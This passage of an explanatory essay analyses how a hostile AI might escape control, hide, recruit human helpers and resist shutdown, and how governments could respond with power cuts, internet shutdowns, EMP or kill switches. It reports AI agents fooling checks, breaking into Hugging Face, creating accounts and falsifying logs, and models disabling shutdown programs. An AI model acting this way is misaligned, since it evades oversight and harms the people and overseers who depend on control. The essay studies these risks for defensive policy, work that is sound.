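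The arrival date matters more. Karnofsky points out that a later arrival would raise his estimate, and by the same logic an earlier one would lower it. His assumed training run of 10³⁰ operations was already about ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available in 2036. If human-level AI arrives before 2030, as some forecasters now expect, its training run will probably be much smaller. With a training run of 10²⁷ operations and his figure for the compute needed to run each AI, the first population would be about 320,000. That many tireless hackers would still be dangerous, but they would not outnumber their opponents.

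The larger population would also be conspicuous on real hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip could run at most ten of Karnofsky's copies. Running 320 million of them would take 32 million chips, which would draw about 22 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but they would have to need far less for such a population to go unnoticed. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could house a huge population in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, but on these numbers it would be a long time before a newly escaped AI could hide one.

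### Could it hide until it was ready?

An AI doesn't need great intelligence to foresee the conflict, because any system that can predict how people behave can predict that they will switch off something that threatens them. OpenAI's agents expected a check that didn't exist, so they spent days trying to fool it. But an AI only has a reason to hide if its goals conflict with people's and last beyond its current task. Karnofsky assumes that an AI would have such goals instead of arguing for it.

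He compares the waiting to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then join quickly once they see a chance of winning. In the meantime, he expects occasional incidents in which AIs try to steal, lie or exploit security holes, but he doesn't expect these to stop the world from using AI. The events of 2026 fit that prediction quite well, though they fit equally well with the view that AI systems are bad at waiting.

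Waiting is also risky for the AI. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance in a year. If there is a 50% chance that its developer will replace or retrain it before then, waiting gives it a 45% chance of winning, so it should wait. If that risk is 95%, waiting gives it only a 4.5% chance, and it would do better to attack now. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so an early hostile AI might have to act while it was still weak, which would give people a warning. The AI would not have to hurry if it could pass its goals on to its successor or expected later models to share them.

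### Where would it live?

In an appendix on how AIs could avoid shutdown, Karnofsky says they would need at least one "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Human allies could buy the land and rent the computers, so that on paper everything belonged to people. AIs already running on a company's servers could exploit security holes to appear to be doing their jobs. OpenAI's agents did something like this on a small scale when they turned a service for installing software into a message board. AIs operating military equipment could defend territory themselves, or make a deal with a government. Once a headquarters could do enough damage, states might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today.

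Restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers wouldn't necessarily help. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's description of that world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could rent idle machines with little competition from other AIs, and to outsiders, its operation might look like a few people running a trading business.

An AI might get computers and money in these ways, but it would also need physical means to overpower armies. RAND has examined a harder version of that problem.

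### What would it need in the physical world?

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, summarizes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change, not whether it would try.

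They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone because people are too numerous and too dispersed. Fires in the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

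Disease was more plausible. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The AI's main difficulty would then be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary global warming would not drive humans extinct, since survivors could move toward the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide, and some of these last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but producing it would still require an industry roughly the size of the plastics industry, or a smaller one that ran for many years without anyone stopping it.

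An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes. It would have to:

- have extinction as an objective;
- control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough;
- keep going after the people who maintained it were dead.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail, but they thought someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps by accident.

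Extinction is a much stricter test than military defeat, since a few thousand survivors near the South Pole would hardly affect the outcome of a war but would matter enormously to the future of the species. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a similar reply, arguing that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry and could order some people to kill others or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. This answers Vermeer's point about isolated communities, but only by assuming that the AI has already won. Only the last requirement still counts against an AI victory because, as Richards and colleagues pointed out, AI depends on people for its power and chips. An AI that killed or alienated its workers too early would soon struggle to keep itself running.

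Robots could eventually remove that dependence. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes robots as the potential arms and legs of an AI and warns that millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. The paper counts self-driving cars and drones as robots, and puts the total far above the American government's civilian and military workforce combined. It considers robots most dangerous when they can move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an advanced AI, whereas a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do very little.

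A hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach illustrates the danger. Drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs are slow because robots have replaced many of the workers who knew how to do them.

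Such an attack would be a national disaster, and it would not require robots that can do an electrician's job. Winning a long war would require millions of such robots, along with factories that could build and repair them without people. Until those exist, a hostile AI would depend on human workers, whom it would have to pay, trick or coerce.

### Would people help it?

There is now good evidence that AI can out-argue people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which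 kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |

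In the first two experiments, AI shifted agreement by 13.9 points on average. The elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to the AI, and no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

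The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

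A fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did as well as what they thought. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Among participants who took a follow-up survey a median of ten months later, the AI's influence on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants were also paid to take part in the conversation, and giving pennies to a respected charity is much easier than helping a stranger who might be planning a crime.

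So the experiments don't show that an AI could convert people to its cause, but it might not have to. Someone who rents a warehouse or delivers a package needs only a plausible story and a fee, and their opinion ten months later doesn't matter. Karnofsky also mentions blackmail, and honest offers of good treatment after the AI takes power. The larger problem for the AI is secrecy. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help it, contacting a million people would produce 100 helpers and 999,900 possible witnesses. The AI could avoid most of that risk by recruiting people who don't know whom they are working for, as many criminal groups already do.

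### Would it be too fast to stop?

In computer networks, software that isn't superintelligent can already act much faster than the organizations that oversee it. OpenAI's agents broke deep into Hugging Face's systems within hours, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

The claim about a sudden jump in ability is more doubtful. In his 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted that a paperclip-making AI would hide its aims, but rejected the idea that AI would rapidly become far more capable. He wrote that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities within that time, so he was somewhat too pessimistic, but this progress is far short of the explosive growth he rejected. Yudkowsky answered that he would be "pretty shocked" if ordinary life were still going on two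 years after an AI passed a demanding hour-long test of all the human abilities that conversation can reveal.

Caplan thought dangerous AIs were plausible, mainly because governments would build them on purpose. He found this no more frightening than the hostile governments that already exist. That comparison works only while an AI is roughly as powerful as a state, which is the point he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

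Physical processes also limit how fast an AI could act. A factory takes months or years to build, however fast the AI thinks, and an epidemic takes time to spread. An AI that had to build its weapons after the conflict began would give its opponents time to react. The five premises therefore depend on one another, because speed during the conflict is decisive only if the slow preparation was done earlier without anyone noticing.

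### Would it fight at all?

Even an AI that could win might prefer not to fight. A standard analysis in political science treats war as a failure to reach a bargain. Suppose that an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100, the AI has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI can expect 60 from war (70 minus 10) and humanity can expect 20 (30 minus 10). Any agreement that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is better than war for both.

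Such bargains can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI knows it has a 90% chance of winning, it won't accept less than 80. If people think its chance is only 50%, they expect 40 from fighting and won't offer more than 60, so no agreement is possible.

Another reason is that neither side can commit to keeping its promises. Suppose the two are evenly matched today, but the AI will have a 90% chance of winning next year. Whatever it promises now, it can then demand at least 80, leaving people with 20 or less. People can expect 40 from fighting now, so they have a reason to attack first, and the AI will see this too if it is clever enough.

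In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI and argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and the systems' abilities may increase suddenly. His analysis concerns AI with broadly human abilities. A bargain with a superintelligence might be easier to reach but worth much less to people. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1% of the disputed value by fighting, it will refuse any offer below 98%. People would avoid a war but keep at most 2% of what was in dispute.

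*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) is more hopeful. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a paperclip-making superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then makes the situation worse for people in stages.

At first, governments can still punish the AI, but they will do so only if punishing it harms them less than letting the theft pass. In that case, the AI expects to be punished and buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

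Next, suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but people can leave it for rival superintelligences. If it takes everything, people will leave and produce zinc for a rival, so it may take a moderate amount each year instead.

A single all-powerful AI has no rivals, but if it takes everything, people have no reason to keep producing. Suppose that stealing gives it 100 units of zinc this year and 10 in every later year, while a moderate tax gives it 40 every year. Thompson's condition for choosing the tax is

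δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

where δ is the value it places today on a unit of zinc it will receive next year. The tax wins if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because a digital system has no natural lifespan. He also warns that designing AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers favor as a way to make it less power-hungry, could encourage a powerful AI to take everything at once.

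In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance, and will if it values the later delivery more than what it would gain by ignoring people. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

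The restraint he describes may be very unpleasant. He acknowledges that the AI might enslave people and would then feed, educate and treat them only as far as this increased their output.

His result also depends on human work remaining valuable to the AI. In the example, the AI might instead take everything, build its own machines where people used to live, and get 50 units a year from them rather than 10. Stealing would then give it 100 units at the start and 50 a year afterwards, compared with 40 a year from the tax, so stealing would be better however patient the AI is. Greater patience would increase the advantage, because the AI would give more weight to later years.

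Thompson answers that the AI would still leave simple work to people and save its own capacity for harder problems, as a surgeon might employ a typist even if she types faster than the typist does. That holds while the AI's capacity is scarce. If it can easily copy itself and build robots, it can do the simple work too, and the land and energy that keep people alive may be worth more to it than anything they produce. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI that needs nothing from them to limit the damage it causes, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

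In his harsher models, people also can't hurt the AI, so if it spares them, it loses only the zinc they keep. Real people might bomb its data centers or build a rival AI. An AI that expected this would have a reason to disarm or kill them even if their work was valuable. A military threat too weak to defeat the AI could therefore still provoke it.

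## What could a government do against an AI that had spread across the internet?

An AI can't run without electricity, so officials who know which building it is in can try to cut the power. This is much harder once copies are running in unknown places and in several countries. Measures broad enough to reach every copy would also disable much of what people need to survive and fight back.

### When the AI is in a known building

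Even in this easier case, a government could be slow to act. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They place cutting power last among six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

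| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for unusual behavior | Developer, or the business running the AI | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
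| Shut down the data center | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can contact it |
| Force others to disconnect the site from the network | Network companies and internet exchanges | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal powers |
| Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

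In one example, the early responses fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented space in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It creates login credentials that nobody has listed and sends the firm false activity logs. The original developer can't switch the agent off, because the license gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

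If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the government's most realistic option would be a court order. Disconnecting a data center from the grid would be a weak substitute, because data centers have backup power, which kept them running after they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Officials would therefore have to stop the generators too, which probably means getting people into the building.

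These obstacles are mostly legal and organizational, and a government might quickly override them if civilization were at stake. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous AI because officials would be more likely to hesitate over it. That hesitation could also matter in a worse case, because an AI that later spreads around the world may start out moderately dangerous and in a known building.

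### When nobody knows where all the copies are

Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so an escaped AI could run in many more buildings than it could have been trained in, and those buildings are smaller and harder to spot. Colgan and colleagues warn that shutting it down is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

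Destroying 99% of an AI's copies could be almost useless or nearly decisive, depending on that speed. Suppose officials destroy 990 of 1,000 copies in a day. If the remaining ten double in number every day, there will be 1,280 a week later. If they double only once a month, perhaps because the owners of large computers notice intruders, they will take seven months to reach that number, and officials can use that time to search again.

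Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point discussed an AI attack on national infrastructure in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. She said that AI already exists on phones, laptops and physical networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Her point is fair for AI in general but overstates the difficulty of stopping one very large model. Today's largest models need several specialized chips working together, so an ordinary phone could carry out such a model's instructions but could not run a copy of it.

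Borders and late detection make the search harder. An American court order has no direct force over a data center in a country that refuses to cooperate. The AI might also spread for months before anyone notices, as could have happened after the break-ins involving Anthropic that the victims missed. By the time the first search begins, there may be too many copies to find.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that officials have judged it an imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the survival of the American government. He looks for technical measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. Two of them, a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and an internet shutdown, use means that states already have. The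 third is to release specialized AI programs against the rogue AI, which he considers more promising than the other two but highly speculative.

### Could a nuclear pulse destroy its computers?

When a nuclear weapon explodes at high altitude, its radiation knocks electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces a brief, intense electromagnetic pulse over a wide area. Wires and circuits on the ground act as antennas and pick up a sudden voltage.

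The pulse has three parts. The first, called E1, is very fast and does most of the damage to electronics. The second resembles lightning. The third lasts longer and can badly damage long-distance power lines.

The standard figure for the strongest E1 field is 50,000 volts per meter. Multiplying the field by the length of a conductor gives a rough idea of the voltage, so for a 1 cm antenna it is

50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts.

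That could permanently damage small components attached to the antenna. Longer wires collect more energy, so equipment on long cables is more vulnerable. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the field stops growing at around this strength.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless, metal-clad building cuts the field tenfold, to 5,000 volts per meter, which leaves about 50 volts across the same centimeter. Brick and concrete block less, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities, which would be the main targets, may have especially good shielding. He thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

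A government might find it easier to damage the AI's electricity supply than its chips, but this would also hurt people, perhaps more than the AI, because data centers have backup generators and most homes do not.

The number of weapons needed is another problem. A single burst below 100 km can affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the maximum field. Only about 100,000 square kilometers get more than three quarters of the maximum. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts.

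For a global attack, he assumes as an extreme example that the target is 10% of the world's land. The total is about 150 million square kilometers, so the calculation is

10% × 150 million = 15 million square kilometers;
15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150 bursts.

Covering all land would take about 1,500 weapons. Whoever launched them would also have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each explosion. Nobody knows how long that takes, and an AI that survived the first explosions could use the time to protect what was left.

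Attacking a short list of data centers would take far fewer nuclear weapons, but a government that had such a list could cut power to those sites instead.

Other countries' reactions could be worse than the pulse itself. The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple their infrastructure, and they would have no way to tell the attack from the start of a nuclear war. Without prior communication and a believable explanation, nuclear-armed countries, even American partners, might fire back. The explanation would be hard to believe during a crisis, particularly if people suspected the AI had faked it.

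An electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it did enough damage, the weapons were available, it hurt the AI more than humanity's ability to resist, and no other country retaliated. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. The third could fail if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, because the attack might then leave it working while people lost power and communications.

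### Could anyone shut down the internet?

A government could try to shut down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. The internet has no central switch because it consists of separate networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count, that direct traffic among themselves. He considers three ways to break it.

The first option is to interfere with routing. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which internet addresses it can reach, and neighboring networks use these announcements to choose a path for data. A few very large "Tier 1" companies form the internet's backbone. If they all withdrew their announcements at about the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

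To do this alone, the American government would need to control most or all of those companies, and most are probably outside the United States. There is no published list of them. The companies' monitoring systems would probably detect the change, and some might automatically reverse it. A newer security system for routing relies on digital certificates from five regional registries, so someone who controlled or hacked the registries could make networks reject valid routes. But few networks seem to use this system. In a small and unrepresentative survey from 2022, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested an early version of it.

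The second way is to disable the domain name system, which turns names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organizations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is the measure the American government could come closest to carrying out alone.

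The effect would be gradual, because many other computers keep temporary copies of the records. Most lookups would probably fail after a day. But an AI could store the numbers in advance and never need to look up the names. People rely on the names much more, so the measure could harm the defenders more than it harms the AI.

The third way is to disconnect cables. Internet companies exchange traffic in buildings called internet exchange points, and counts of these vary from more than 1,000 to more than 1,500. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and undersea cables carry over 99% of the internet traffic between continents. Nobody could disconnect all of this quickly, but traffic is very concentrated. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. According to one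 estimate from 2016, 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centers in a single Virginia county.

That would still leave satellites, connections within countries, and large companies' private cables. Disconnecting the exchanges by hand would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Bombing each site would be quicker, but there are probably too many to destroy without other countries' help.

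Such a shutdown would slow the AI's copying more than its planning. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours, and a connection a hundred times slower needs about nine days. But the slower connection can send a 10-kilobyte message containing new instructions in less than a hundredth of a second. A few surviving satellite links might therefore let the copies keep working together, even if they could hardly multiply.

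None of these measures would delete anything. Copies already running would keep running, and people would have to find them without using the internet. Banks, hospitals, factories, traffic systems and armed forces also depend on the internet, so the harm to people would grow with every day of the shutdown. The shutdown would be justified only if the government had some way to use the time.

### What the RAND study leaves out

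Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world. This is a narrower claim than saying force is hopeless, because he deliberately considered only global measures that one country could carry out alone and that would work at short notice. Those criteria exclude most of what a government would normally try.

He left out cutting power to particular data centers and isolating parts of a network. He also excluded bombing power stations or computing sites and using high-powered microwave weapons, because after a brief first look they seemed hard to carry out worldwide. Deterrence, coercion and persuasion were also outside his scope. He expects that some of the omitted options would be essential to any real strategy.

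The largest omission from Vermeer's study is cooperation that governments arrange in advance. If officials in many countries already knew whom to call and what to disconnect, they could act locally at the same time, without anyone having to control the whole internet. Vermeer recommends this cooperation and thinks it would create options he could not consider in his study.

Joint power cuts would be most promising against an AI that needs a lot of specialized hardware. Most advanced AI chips are in large data centers, whose owners and locations are usually known. Governments that switched off all those sites together could cut off most of the AI's computing power without working out which machines it was using. This would do enormous damage, since every other service on those machines would stop too, but probably much less than 150 nuclear explosions would.

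This would fail against an AI that could run well on small computers or had built its own power supply and chip factories. It could also fail if one country with many chips refused to take part, perhaps because it doubted the warning or hoped to use the AI itself. RAND's scenario is close to the worst case, since Vermeer supposes the AI might be able to survive without human maintenance.

### How officials and analysts responded in exercises

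RAND has also tested how people might make these decisions. In four exercises over two months, beginning in spring 2025, players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group consisted entirely of officials.

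Each exercise lasted two hours and had two stages. In the first, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and control systems for water and power. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second stage was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives were unknown.

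In the first stage, players spent much of their effort trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading, so a government that wrongly blamed China might threaten the country whose help it most needed.

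The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this difficulty is realistic, since nine days passed before anyone traced it to OpenAI's agents.

Players looked for measures that would be useful whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defenses of essential services and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they didn't know which were most at risk or whether the government could do it. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general categories of critical infrastructure for a list of what to protect.

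In the second stage, every group wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve and how to communicate with it. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so a plan might never reach the people who had to carry it out.

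Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should help. Some players thought that people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far. This is evidence of how unprepared they felt, but not of whether an AI could win. RAND decided in advance how far the AI would spread, and a two-hour discussion can't test whether a power cut or a counterattack would have worked. The players also had no detailed plans to draw on. Smith and colleagues intend to repeat the exercise with better information and ready-made plans, which would show whether preparation changes what people decide.

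### What preparation would involve

An emergency plan needs a rule for when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies don't agree on the best warning signs, and detection relies mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring.

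They recommend that developers write clear procedures for passing warnings to senior staff, and practice them regularly. Governments should consider making developers report serious incidents, creating protected channels for employees who want to raise concerns, and helping track where large amounts of computing power are. Tracking would be particularly useful for a joint shutdown, since officials can't switch off data centers they don't know about.

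Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, point out that a vague definition of lost control can cause two opposite mistakes. Officials may raise the alarm over minor faults until nobody listens, or they may miss an early sign of something serious. They therefore distinguish three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop:

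- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the level of economic damage that the American government uses to identify a national emergency.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Emergency planning can make the most difference in the middle category, because a company can usually deal with a deviation by itself, and strict loss of control is by definition irreversible. But officials may not know at first which category they are facing. Somani and colleagues recommend containment measures that are both fast and flexible, which would let a government start with a small step, such as isolating one site, and do more as evidence came in.

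### What kill switches existed by late 2026?

After the attack on Hugging Face, American politicians proposed several laws that would require an emergency stop for AI. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, stop them from producing output, cut off users and suspend particular accounts.

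The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after a serious incident. These incidents include unintended AI behavior that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include cases where an AI sabotages a shutdown, conceals its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. A company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime, and could be fined up to $20 million a day if it refused.

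The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train, if a company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. It excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack that drew attention to it. A court could decide otherwise, because the bill's definition of one kind of testing requires a controlled environment, and some of the agents ran on a model that was already public. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by specifying that the exemption ends when an AI reaches real outside systems.

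| Measure | What it would do | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a shutdown ability and let the government order its use | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Require an emergency stop, mainly under the developer's control | A senator's attempt to fast-track it failed on September 16 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency develop standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced on September 15 |
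| California executive order | Ask for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and independent checks | The governor signed it in September |

John Kennedy, the Republican behind the Senate bill, had asked to advance it by unanimous consent, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság compares his approach with Lieu's in *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). A government that controlled the switch would gain great power over private companies, but leaving it to the companies would make the final safeguard depend on businesses that are racing to build stronger models.

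Colgan and colleagues make the more practical criticism that such proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it. A shutdown order to OpenAI would work while the AI was on OpenAI's computers, but it would not stop a stolen copy in another country.

In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The US federal accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed that month was voluntary. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in December that the accord relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety.

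Companies have gone further than legislators in building controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitors the reasoning of other agents and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The deadline may be the bigger improvement, since the company received an alert in June but let the test continue.

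Monitoring can also miss the behavior it is meant to catch. Anthropic tested its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system caught eight of the attacks every time, while half of the 40 went undetected all ten times. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

The software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. A business can stop a single request or, in an emergency, its whole account. This should work well for an agent that uses only the credentials its owner gave it. However, OpenAI's agents found some credentials themselves and created new administrator accounts, and a business can't block access it doesn't know about.

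There is also evidence that a switch should be out of the AI's reach. In experiments that Világgazdaság describes, researchers gave agents tasks in an environment where a program would eventually shut them down. Some models changed or disabled the program so they could finish. Stopping the agent's own software may not be enough. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the computers running the model, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*.

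These controls work best inside an organization that knows what it is running. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks AI agents, says a universal kill switch is close to impossible today and compares it to shutting down the whole internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. That is sensible advice for a business, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for an AI that has no owner.

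A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, comes closer to solving that problem. Under the proposal, AI chips would work only while they had a valid operating license. If each license had to be renewed every few weeks, a government could stop an escaped AI by refusing renewals, without knowing which chips the AI was using. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to defeat, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use them. Existing chips without the mechanism would keep working, so the protection would be incomplete until their owners replaced most of them.

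## Could only a friendly superintelligence stop a hostile one?

Bombs, power cuts and an internet shutdown all look unreliable against an AI that has already spread around the world. Some people conclude that humanity would need a superintelligence on its own side. Their argument has four steps:

1. A hostile superintelligence could defeat humans and any weaker AI.
2. Only another superintelligence could therefore resist it.
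3. A second superintelligence that was not friendly would be another threat to people.
4. The defender would therefore have to be a friendly superintelligence.

Even if all four steps are right, it follows only that people would need a friendly superintelligence to stop a hostile one. People might fail to build one in time, or it might lose.

### Where the argument comes from

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a friendly AI that would pass the human level and then decide how much power to take. He thought it would probably become a "Sysop" (short for "system operator"), which would act as an operating system for the Solar System and stop anyone from attacking or enslaving anyone else. For example, a person could do anything with his own matter, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error.

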